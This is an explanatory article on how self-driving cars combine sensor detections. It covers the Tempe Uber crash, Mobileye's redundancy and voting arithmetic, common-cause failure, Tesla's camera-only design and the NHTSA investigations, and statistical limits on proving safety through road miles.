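In the last column, whatever caused the detector's error in the first frame causes the same error in every later frame, so later frames add no information. If errors are independent, a miss divides the odds by 9, and a detection followed by a miss returns the probability to 0.50.

Integrated probabilistic data association, a method that radar engineers developed in the 1990s, turns this into a working tracker. At each step the tracker lowers the existence probability slightly, because the object may have left, and predicts where the object should be now. It then collects the measurements that fall inside a search area around that position and multiplies the odds by

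*L* = 1 − *d* + *d* × Σ (*f*/*c*)

Here *d* is the probability that a real object produces a detection inside the search area, and the sum is over the measurements in that area. For each measurement, *f* is the probability density of a real detection at its position, and *c* is the density of false detections there.

When *d* is 0.9, an empty search area gives an *L* of 0.1, so the odds fall tenfold. A single measurement close to the predicted position, where *f* is 20 times *c*, gives an *L* of 18.1. But a single measurement near the edge of the area, where *f* is half of *c*, gives an *L* of 0.55, so the odds fall even though the detector reported something. A lone detection therefore raises the odds only if it is close enough to the predicted position.

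### When repeated sightings repeat an error

Successive frames from one camera are rarely independent. A life-sized figure on a bus-shelter poster looks much the same in every frame, and a pedestrian hidden from the camera by low sun stays hidden from one frame to the next.

Even a small share of lasting errors limits how much repeated detections can raise confidence. Suppose that one empty spot in 100 contains something like the poster, which triggers a false detection every time, and that the remaining false detections are random, so that the overall rate is still 10%. Three detections in a row now give an existence probability of 0.985 instead of 0.9986, and a fourth doesn't raise it. The calculated error rate for a tracker that assumes independence would be one in 730 such objects, but the actual rate would be about one in 70.

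To get past this limit, the car needs observations that fail for different reasons. Driving past the shelter helps a little because the viewing angle changes. Lidar helps more because it measures a flat panel where a real person would have depth. Arguments for agreement over time therefore usually lead to arguments for using several types of sensor.

### How steady detections are from one frame to the next

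Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, ran a common detector on video of a car ahead on a motorway. At close range, the detector's confidence stayed at 0.90 or above. Beyond about 70 metres it fluctuated, with brief drops to 0.24, although the car remained visible throughout. With a fixed confidence threshold of 0.4, the car would disappear from the object list and reappear.

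Their proposed measure is the farthest distance at which a detector is still reliable. For each frame, they multiply the confidence score by the overlap between the detected and labelled boxes. They then estimate the average and spread of this product at each distance. A detector counts as reliable at a given distance if the product exceeds a chosen quality threshold with a chosen probability. For example, suppose two detectors both average 0.6 at some distance, and the quality threshold is 0.5. If the first has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 84% of its frames pass. If the second has a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 69% do. A developer who requires 80% would accept the first detector at that distance and reject the second.

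Jiang and colleagues collected 1,231 images of a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres on a test track in Virginia. They recorded in clear daylight, then in heavy artificial rain by day, at night, and at night under street lights. The distance at which one detector reliably detected the car was much shorter in daytime rain than in clear daylight. They report that their measure showed differences between conditions that standard detection metrics did not.

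The measure is a good argument for testing sequences instead of isolated frames, but it gives only the chance of success in one frame and treats the errors around the average as independent. If half the frames fail, three failures in a row occur one time in eight when failures are independent, and more often when they cluster. This matters because a tracker can't bridge long runs of failures. The test also kept only the most confident box of the right class in each image, so it provides little evidence about false detections.

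### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains one of the most detailed public records of a perception failure.

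The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
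| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its class changed. Without earlier positions, it couldn't determine that the object was moving sideways across the road. When the class stayed the same for a moment, the software assigned the usual goal for that class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along the lane. It assigned no goal to "other" objects and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. A pedestrian outside a crosswalk had no assigned goal either, though the software could predict a crossing from her speed if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

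A tracker that kept one existence probability and one history for the object, whatever its class, would have had several seconds of evidence that something solid was moving towards the car's lane. The car still had room to stop when the system first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle. It was about 50 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

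By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had detected an emergency. Uber had designed it to then withhold braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. After that second, full braking could no longer prevent the crash, and in that case the system was designed only to sound a warning and slow the car gradually.

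The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Tracking was therefore not the only problem. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of general safety, because Uber ran the simulation itself on the case it had just fixed, but it does suggest that the sensors had supplied enough information.

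A week after the crash, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, said in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that the police video seemed to show how hard it is to detect and classify objects. The NTSB's record supports him on classification, but detection worked at least well enough to keep an object in view for more than five seconds.

### Separate channels and a majority vote

Mobileye has also made the most explicit argument that redundancy reduces the hours of testing needed. It sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology built on this design, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but anyone can check the mathematics.

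Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set a target of one accident caused by a sensing error per billion hours of driving. A lemma they prove about testing by miles implies that showing this directly would take more than a billion hours of data. At 300 hours of driving per car per year, collecting a billion hours in one year would take about 3.3 million cars.

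The paper proposes three separately engineered subsystems, each based on different technology. Each decides whether the current situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A subsystem can miss a danger or report one that doesn't exist, which the paper calls a ghost. The voting rule determines how the two errors trade off. For the figures below, each subsystem is assumed to miss 1 in 1,000 dangers and report a ghost in 1 in 1,000 safe situations, with all errors independent.

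| The car brakes if danger is reported by | Misses per million dangers | Ghosts per million safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two channels | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both of two channels | 1,999 | 1 |
| At least two of three channels | 3 | 3 |

Two channels can nearly eliminate one type of error, but only by doubling the other. Three channels with a majority vote reduce both.

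A majority vote among three channels reduces the test hours needed because it can fail only if at least two channels fail together. Let *p* be the highest rate at which any channel makes either type of error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that each of the three pairs of channels fails together at a rate of at most *c* × *p*², where *c* is 1 for independent errors. The total is then at most 3*cp*² for misses and 3*cp*² for ghosts, or 6*cp*² overall. If *p* is one in 100,000 hours and *c* is 1, this comes to 0.6 errors per billion hours, which meets the target. Each channel therefore needs on the order of 100,000 hours of data instead of a billion. About 330 cars could record that in a year, and the developer can replay the recordings after every major software update.

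Mobileye has since extended the idea beyond yes-or-no questions. A majority vote can settle whether to brake, but three systems may give three different answers about where the lane runs. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of company slides by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, describes a primary system that predicts the lane, a guardian that checks the prediction, and a fallback that takes over if the guardian rejects it. The design fails only if two of the three systems fail, for instance if the primary is wrong and the guardian approves its prediction. If the errors are independent, the overall failure rate is again proportional to the square of each system's failure rate.

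Mobileye also explains in the slides why it doesn't feed all the sensors into one network. In a toy example, radar and lidar are easy to learn from and the camera is hard. A network trained on all three together learns the easy signals first, and training then does little to make it learn the hard one, so for a long time it is no better than a single sensor. Training separate systems and combining their outputs by vote avoids this. The example has a proof, but its data are artificial and Mobileye chose it to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a real car.

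According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, and its production design combines the two systems. Mobileye contrasts this with sensors that only complement each other. If the camera supplies an object's class and the lidar its distance, the car loses essential information when either one fails, so neither sensor is a backup for the other.

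*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) sets two requirements for the whole car. Its mean time between failures must be at least as long as that of human drivers, and it must avoid unreasonable risk, with the provider stating openly what it counts as unreasonable. The second requirement is needed because people would not excuse a reckless error just because the average is good. Mobileye sets separate targets for perception and for driving decisions, and counts only perception errors that inevitably lead to a crash. A detector is therefore not penalised for losing a pedestrian for one frame in 60 if this has no effect on the car. But someone has to judge which errors would have led to a crash, usually when no crash has happened.

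Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* estimates roughly 50,000 hours of driving between injuries in the United States, based on 3.2 trillion miles driven a year, about 6 million injury accidents and an average speed of 10 mph. The benchmark is crude. At 30 mph, the average that the 2017 paper assumes, it would be about 18,000 hours, and 6 million looks high for accidents that injure someone. Mobileye's slides use one failure per 1,000 hours as an example for a single sensor type. If errors were independent, a two-out-of-three vote would increase the time between failures to about 333,000 hours, well above the benchmark.

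### What a shared cause does to the numbers

This calculation depends on the channels' misses being independent. Suppose two channels each miss 1 object in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object 1 time in a million. If 5% of each channel's misses instead have a common cause that affects both, the two channels miss the same object about 51 times in a million, 50 from the common cause and about 1 by coincidence. That joint rate is about 50 times higher, and adding the second channel reduces misses by a factor of about 20 instead of 1,000.

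When one cause makes several sensing channels miss at once, reliability engineers call it common-cause failure. To keep the rate of joint misses within twice what it would be if the channels failed independently, the channels could share only about 0.1% of their misses. In Mobileye's example with three sensors, a 5% share would cut the time between failures from 333,000 hours to between about 6,500 and 19,000, depending on whether each common cause disables two channels or all three. Both figures are below the benchmark of 50,000 hours.

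Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence through *c*, and the method seems to tolerate it well. If channels fail together 50 times as often as independence implies, each needs only about seven times as much data, because the requirement grows with the square root of *c*. But this assumes *c* stays fixed as the channels improve. If a fixed 5% of failures have a common cause, making each channel ten times better makes the pair only ten times better, rather than a hundred times. By the paper's bound, each channel would then need to fail less than about once in 300 million hours, which would eliminate most of the promised reduction in data.

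The 2017 paper uses physics to assess how independent the sensors are. Radar copes with bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while the reverse is true of cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but according to the paper, they would cause different types of error. Cameras would miss objects, while lidar would report objects that aren't there because particles in the air reflect its light. A vote among the sensors could therefore still correct the errors. The false detections would also make the car drive slowly, which would make an unnecessary stop less dangerous.

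This is plausible, but it isn't a measurement. The paper reports no error correlations between camera, lidar and radar, and the independence in the slides is only an assumption. A correlation is straightforward to estimate when errors are common. Suppose testers run two channels on the same 100,000 labelled objects and each misses 1,000. If the errors were independent, both channels would miss the same object about 10 times, so if testers find 60 joint misses, *c* is about 6. The labels need to come from a better source than the sensors under test. If annotators draw boxes only around what they can see in the camera and lidar data, objects that both sensors missed aren't counted, and the channels look more independent than they are.

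To meet the target of one error per billion hours, each pair of channels may fail together only about once in 6 billion hours for each type of error. Testing that directly would take more driving than the method was meant to save. Developers therefore have to extrapolate from everyday misses to rare, serious ones, with no particular reason to expect the correlation between the channels' failures to stay the same. A lorry can hide an object from every sensor on the roof, and separate networks may all miss a certain kind of object if nobody labelled it for any of them.

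In the Tempe crash, the common cause of failure came after the sensors. According to the NTSB, none of the sensors had failed, and both radar and lidar detected Herzberg. All their data went through the same tracker, which discarded her tracking history. Uber had also switched off the car's one independent channel, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, and the NTSB found that this had removed a layer of redundancy. Redundancy therefore depends much more on how far the sensors' data travel towards the brakes before reaching shared software than on the number of sensors.

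The claimed 10,000-fold reduction in test hours therefore remains unproven. A second sensor is still useful, since even a 20-fold reduction in missed objects is large.

### Braking for objects that aren't there

The even starting odds in the first example were too high, because at any moment most places on the road ahead don't contain anything that calls for hard braking. Suppose instead that the odds start at 1 to 999 and each independent detection still multiplies them by 9.

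| Detections in a row | Existence probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.98 |

Two detections are enough to pass the braking threshold of 0.02 from the calibration example. A developer who wants near certainty has to wait for five detections, which takes half a second with one camera at ten frames a second. At 50 km/h, the car covers 7 metres in that time. Two independent sensors supply two observations per tenth of a second, so they reach five detections in about 0.3 seconds. Using more than one sensor reduces both false braking and delay, which may be the best practical argument for it.

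Uber's one-second delay protected against false braking but had a serious drawback. After removing it, Uber told the NTSB that it had seen no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing only at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this result doesn't show how a faster car would behave.

The danger of false braking depends on the car's speed and how closely the vehicle behind is following. The clearest regulatory verdict so far is reported in Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). On 2 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, closed its preliminary evaluation of those cars, citing a low demonstrated hazard. That supports developers who would accept some false braking rather than risk failing to detect a person. The support is limited, though, because the drivers of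 those cars could override the brakes and a passenger in a robotaxi usually can't.

### Cameras alone

Tesla rejects the case for using several types of sensor. It stopped using radar in 2021, and NHTSA says its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, now "relies exclusively on vision-based cameras" (quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). A human driver has to supervise the system despite its name.

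The argument for this choice is serious. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote at the time that vision had become so good that radar was making the combined signal noisier, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. He added that humans drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. When radar indicates an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software must rely on one of them. If radar often registers bridges or metal signs as stopped cars, relying on it causes false braking, and ignoring it makes it pointless. Using one sensor type also means less hardware to buy and keep aligned.

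The statistical reply is that a noisy sensor does no harm if the tracker weights it correctly. If a radar reports detections only slightly more often for real objects than for empty road, its likelihood ratio is just above 1 and each detection barely changes the odds that an object is there. Musk's complaint is therefore about how well Tesla could estimate those weights, which depend on the weather and the type of object. Better radar and better fusion could change whether adding radar helps. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 快科技, reports that Musk has privately conceded that high-resolution radar combined with vision would beat vision alone, while maintaining that no suitable radar was available.

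The comparison with human eyes is weaker. It shows that vision can be enough to drive at a human level in conditions where humans drive well. People also crash in fog and glare, and a driver who can't see usually knows it and slows down.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving system is supposed to detect when its cameras no longer have a clear view and alert the driver, but it doesn't always do so. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after a Tesla using the system killed a pedestrian, and in 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles. The case concerns nine incidents in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. Jalopnik reports that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did neither until just before impact, and it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the warning function after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have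 affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that limits in Tesla's data led the company to report too few cases.

On 2 July 2026, the same day it closed the case on false braking, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. 快科技 reports that one of them covers everything connected with an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". NHTSA believes the document may show that Tesla knew of weaknesses in camera-only perception. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the regulator closes a case or seeks a safety recall.

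The investigation gives those who favor multiple sensor types a well-documented example of common-cause failure. Glare or dust can degrade several of a Tesla's cameras at once, and the car then has no other type of sensor to detect what the cameras miss. The investigation doesn't prove that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. NHTSA has not published a comparison with similar cars that kept radar and drove in the same conditions, and nine incidents among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate without the miles driven in poor visibility. For a supervised car, a reliable warning might also have been enough. A driverless car has nobody to warn, so if its cameras are degraded, it needs either another way to perceive the road or enough remaining vision to stop safely.

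## The case for more road miles

Camera, lidar and radar data can all indicate that a person is standing beside a stop sign, and the car may still do the wrong thing if that person is a road worker holding the sign up. Another sensor wouldn't help, because the car lacks experience. Supporters of road miles argue that a large fleet can supply it. One car rarely encounters anything strange, but thousands of cars together do so all the time, and the developer can train every car on what one of them has encountered. Human drivers have no equivalent, since skidding on spilled oil makes only the driver who skidded more careful.

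### What Waymo and Tesla say they gain from miles

Waymo (2024) wrote that its models can learn and improve with every mile its cars drive. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that "there is no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles". The company argues that a test driver or a simulation can smooth over novel situations without anyone noticing. For example, a test driver who sees a cyclist wobble may take over early, so the developer never finds out what the car would have done. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that the company once trained mainly on manual driving but now has far more driverless miles than manual ones.

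Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its *From the road* (2026) gave more than 220 million through March, so the fleet drove about 3.8 million miles a week from April through June.

Tesla has many more miles, but with a driver supervising. Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence page for European regulators, gives an older total of 6.5 billion miles and claims that the training data includes edge cases and critical situations that most drivers may never meet. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that the fleet was driving about 29 million miles a day by late April, twice as many as in January. Musk had said that "safe unsupervised" driving would need 10 billion miles of data. The latest figure, over 12 billion, comes from Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as reported on a vendor's blog in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving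 Across 12B Miles*. Carscoops points out that customers' cars are still at level 2.

Supervised and driverless miles provide different information. When a Tesla driver takes over, the recording shows what a person thought the car should do, but not what would have happened if the car had followed the software's plan. A driverless car's recording does show how the plan turned out, but someone still has to work out what the car should have done instead.

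### How often a fleet meets something rare

A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles comes up about every two and a half weeks for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week. Waymo says its 270 million miles equal over 300 human lifetimes of driving, or about 900,000 miles each. At that rate, only about one driver in eleven would meet the situation in a lifetime. The table gives average waiting times for fleets driving at roughly Waymo's and Tesla's rates.

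| The situation occurs once in | At 4 million miles a week | At 29 million miles a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 42 hours | 50 minutes |
| 10 million miles | 2.5 weeks | 8 hours |
| 100 million miles | 25 weeks | 3.4 days |
| 1 billion miles | 4.8 years | 5 weeks |

These averages assume that the fleet drives where the situation occurs. A fleet confined to Phoenix could drive a billion miles without producing any data on black ice.

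One encounter with a situation is also not enough to train on. If a developer wants 1,000 examples of something that happens once in 10 million miles, the fleet has to drive 10 billion miles. That takes 48 years at 4 million miles a week and just under a year at 29 million a day. Waymo's fleet is growing, so its wait would be shorter than 48 years, but still long. The case for more miles also depends on learning a lot from each encounter and on models that can generalize to new situations.

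### From one hard brake to new software

Suppose a man crosses the street with a ladder on his shoulder. The detector draws a box around the man but not the ladder, which sticks out two metres into the car's lane, so the car brakes late and hard.

The hard braking triggers a small program on the car to save the sensor data from the seconds before and after. Other triggers are a disagreement between sensors, a low confidence score for something close to the car's path, and a human takeover. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes takeovers as a training signal that takes little work to collect, because they mark the moment of a likely mistake without anyone having to label every frame. A supervised fleet can also run in "shadow mode", in which a person drives while the software only observes. The developer can then look for moments when the software would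 have acted differently from the driver. Waymo's cars have no driver to take over, so the company uses a model it calls the Critic, which reviews driving logs and flags poor driving, along with feedback from riders and local residents.

The car then uploads the clip. Selection matters because nobody could examine everything the fleet records. If triggers save one 20-second clip per 1,000 miles, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week sends back 4,000 clips, which total 22 hours out of roughly 320,000 hours of driving at city speeds.

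One clip of a ladder is too little to train on, so engineers search for similar clips. Software can convert every stored clip into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar lists, and then retrieve the closest matches. These might show people carrying planks, surfboards or rolled-up carpets. The developer can also send the fleet a new trigger for people carrying long objects.

People, or a large model too slow to run in a car, then label the recording. Unlike the car, the labeller can look ahead in the recording. Once the man has walked past, the lidar has measured the ladder from the side, and the labeller can add it to earlier frames where it was barely visible. If the error was in the driving rather than the detection, the label has to be a better manoeuvre. Waymo generates better manoeuvres from the flagged events and trains on them.

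The developer retrains the network on old and new clips together, usually giving the new ones extra weight so that millions of ordinary scenes don't outweigh them. Regression tests then check that the new version handles ladders it hasn't trained on and still passes the older tests. The older tests are necessary because retraining can change behaviour anywhere, and the new network might, for instance, start braking for the shadow of a lamp post. Nebot and Berrio Perez mention replaying recorded drives and ranking the new version's planned paths by safety and comfort. Waymo tests its fixes in simulation, checks them with the Critic, and releases a version only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. In a staged release, a few cars get the update first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong.

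The loop can miss failures at its first step. If the car never notices the ladder and passes 30 centimetres from its end, there is no hard braking or low score to trigger an upload. A model that reviews all the logs afterwards can catch some of these cases. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, its driving software risks "grading its own homework". But Waymo also says it builds the Critic and the driving software from the same underlying model, so the two could share a weakness.

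### Why a model may not need to see every situation

Supporters argue that rare situations consist mostly of common parts, so a fleet doesn't have to meet every possible situation. For example, ten types of road, ten types of road user, ten things a road user might do and ten combinations of light and weather make 10,000 situations from only 40 parts. If the model learns each part well and learns how the parts combine, it can handle most of the 10,000 situations without having seen them.

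In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether more training data helps a model handle types of situation it has not trained on. The group, which included the Chinese car maker Li Auto, sorted recorded drives into 23 scenario types and removed two from training: steering around an obstacle at motorway speed and waiting at a light to turn. With 50,000 training clips, the model's planned paths were further from the human driver's in these two types than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million clips, the gap narrowed sharply, and the model did better on the motorway obstacles than on some types it had trained on. It had apparently combined what it learned from fast driving with what it learned from avoiding obstacles at low speed.

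This is good evidence for the argument, but both situations were easy cases. A driver avoids an obstacle at 110 km/h in much the same way as at 40 km/h. A road worker holding a stop sign is a harder case because the combination changes what the parts mean, and training only on pedestrians and fixed signs would not teach a model this.

Waymo handles some such cases with a vision-language model, which links images to text and was trained using Google's Gemini. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, and the model can recognise the danger and suggest a different route. This strengthens the case for generalisation but slightly weakens the case for miles, because Gemini's knowledge of burning cars didn't come from Waymo's fleet. Waymo doesn't rely on generalisation alone. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," the company's Srikanth Thirumalai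 says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), and a separate system on each car checks every path that the main model proposes.

### What happens when developers add data

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, is the most detailed public study from a robotaxi company. The researchers used 447,000 hours of driving over 5.6 million miles, all by human safety drivers. Their models received five seconds of positions and speeds for nearby road users, along with the road layout and traffic lights, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The researchers scored each model with a logarithmic penalty on the probability it had given to the road users' actual movements.

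Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models at seven levels of computing power to find how best to divide that power between a larger model and more training examples. The best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the best number of examples to *C*^0.44, where *C* is the computing power. A developer with ten times the computing power should therefore use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so they needed far more data for their size. The researchers suspect that this is partly because uncommon driving behaviour takes a lot of data to learn, which would support the case for more road miles.

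The prediction penalty fell roughly as a power law as the computing power used for training grew, though the curve flattened slightly towards the end. Models trained with more computing power also failed less often in 30-second simulations of scenes chosen to be interesting and varied. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Because the count includes excessive caution as well as collisions, it doesn't show how much of the improvement was in safety.

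Another experiment suggests that a car can learn from the traffic around it. Models trained only on other road users could predict the path of Waymo's car, and ten miles of watching others were as useful for training as two to three miles of the car's own driving. But all the observations came from Waymo's cars, so footage from other vehicles may be less useful.

The study leaves two parts of Waymo's claim untested. It used no driverless miles, so it can't show that driverless miles have no substitute. Its models also started from a finished list of objects, so the results don't show whether more miles help a detector recognise something unfamiliar.

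Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, did start from camera images. Most of them worked at the chip maker NVIDIA, so the study is independent of Waymo and Tesla but not of the industry. They trained a simple network on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from the real one. The error followed this curve, where *x* is the number of hours and the error at 16 hours is 1:

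error = 0.543 + 1.358 × *x*^−0.396

Only the second term shrinks as data grows, so the first sets a floor on the error. At 8,192 hours the error is 0.581, and no amount of similar data could reduce it by more than about 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% reduction would take about 4,000 more hours and a 5% reduction about 273,000. A large fleet can collect that much, since Waymo's drives about 300,000 hours a week, assuming the average speed in Waymo's own study. More driving alone can't get the error below the floor, but a better network can help. One with a larger image-processing part matched the smaller network's best result with only about 3,000 hours.

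In simulation, the extra data helped much less. On two motorway routes with almost no traffic, the average distance before the car left the road stopped improving after 256 hours of training data and stayed at around 1 km. Zheng and colleagues also found that prediction and driving improved differently as they added data. Each doubling of their data cut the average prediction error by about 12%, so halving the error would take about 40 times as much data. The simulated safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly from around 200,000 clips.

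| Study | Largest dataset | Prediction error | Driving in simulation | Rare situations scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 447,000 hours | Fell with computing power | Fewer failures | No |
| Naumann and colleagues | 8,192 hours | Fell towards a floor | No gain after 256 hours | No, only by manoeuvre |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30,000 hours | Fell 12% per doubling | Safety gains slowed | Yes, two types |

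### Most miles are routine

Critics object that a bigger fleet mostly records more of what the developer already has, and the data supports them. In NVIDIA's dataset, the car was simply keeping its lane 91.8% of the time, and Baniodeh and colleagues acknowledge that uninteresting behaviour such as driving straight dominates theirs. Tesla acknowledges that it can't directly sort its fleet-wide data by weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. An outsider therefore can't tell from a total of 12 billion miles how often the fleet has met, say, unusual roadworks in the rain.

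Supporters reply that they use the fleet to find rare clips for training, and that the triggers discard nearly everything else. Zheng and colleagues provide the best public evidence for this reply. They picked two scenario types that their model handled badly. Judging by the labels, these involved changing lanes towards a side road and joining a main road from a side road. They then added examples of each while keeping the total training set at 2 million clips.

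| Scenario type | Training examples | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Joining a main road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

In the second type, fewer than 2,000 extra clips cut the error by a quarter. Under the group's power law, cutting the average error by about as much would take four times the whole dataset, or 6 million extra clips. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is for a single scenario type and the second is an average, but the difference is very large. It strongly supports choosing data carefully, and supports a large fleet only to the extent that the fleet is needed to find the clips.

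The "rare" situations in this test were also fairly common. The scarcer type appeared about once in 23 hours of recorded driving. At city speeds, a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles appears about once in 800,000 hours. Critics can accept all the results in the table and still think that situations that rare are too numerous to collect one by one.

### Average error and rare dangers

The other main objection is that average error, like an average detection rate, hides failures in rare situations. Waymo's 5.6 million miles may not include a single example of a situation that occurs on average once in 10 million miles.

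Supporters answer that they use average error to guide development and other tests to decide on a release. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a training process in which the network first learns to copy good human drivers. They concede that this leaves it weak in rare cases. The developer then trains it on selected edge cases and simulated ones, with explicit rewards for safety margins and for needing fewer interventions. Waymo also tests its software in simulation, where the surrounding traffic reacts to what the car does.

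Supporters also have an explanation for the disappointing simulations. A network that copies people drifts slightly off course into positions that careful drivers never got into, so it has no examples of how to recover. Naumann and colleagues think this partly explains the plateau in their results, and suggest adding recordings of recoveries to the training data. Driverless miles include the software's own drifts and recoveries, which may be the best argument for Waymo's view that these miles have no substitute. The argument is plausible but has not been publicly tested, since none of the three studies compared driverless miles with human-driven ones.

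Selective collection has to supply clips for testing as well as training. Suppose the fleet has found 20 clips of people carrying ladders, and the developer trains on 15 and tests on 5. If the new version passes all 5, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that it succeeds more than about 55% of the time. To claim a success rate above 99% with the same confidence, the developer needs about 300 test clips without a failure. If the situation occurs once in 10 million miles, collecting that many takes about 3 billion miles, or more than 14 years at 4 million miles a week. The wait is much shorter if ladders, planks and surfboards count as one situation, but the developer then has to show that a car that handles planks also handles ladders.

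## The case that rare situations are too numerous to meet by driving

If it takes 3 billion miles to collect enough test clips of one rare situation, a developer can't work through thousands of situations that way. Sceptics of road miles make the statistical claim that a developer can't drive far enough to prove a car safe before putting a large fleet on the road. They also argue that the world may contain so many kinds of rare situation that fixing the ones a fleet has met barely reduces the danger from the rest.

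### What failure-free miles can prove

Suppose a car has the same small probability *F* of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*). As in the test for a confidence score of 0.999, a claim with 95% confidence requires this probability to fall to 5%. Setting e^(−*Fn*) equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln 20 / *F* ≈ 3 / *F*

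*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies this to American roads. In 2013, 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that it matches that rate, a self-driving car has to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

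A record with no deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. The table applies the same formulas to less severe events, which are more common and so take much less driving to measure.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles to match it | Miles to estimate it within 20% |
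|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Fleets have grown since 2016. The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" in a mailing-list exchange, because 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. At Waymo's recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles would take 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take 42 years.

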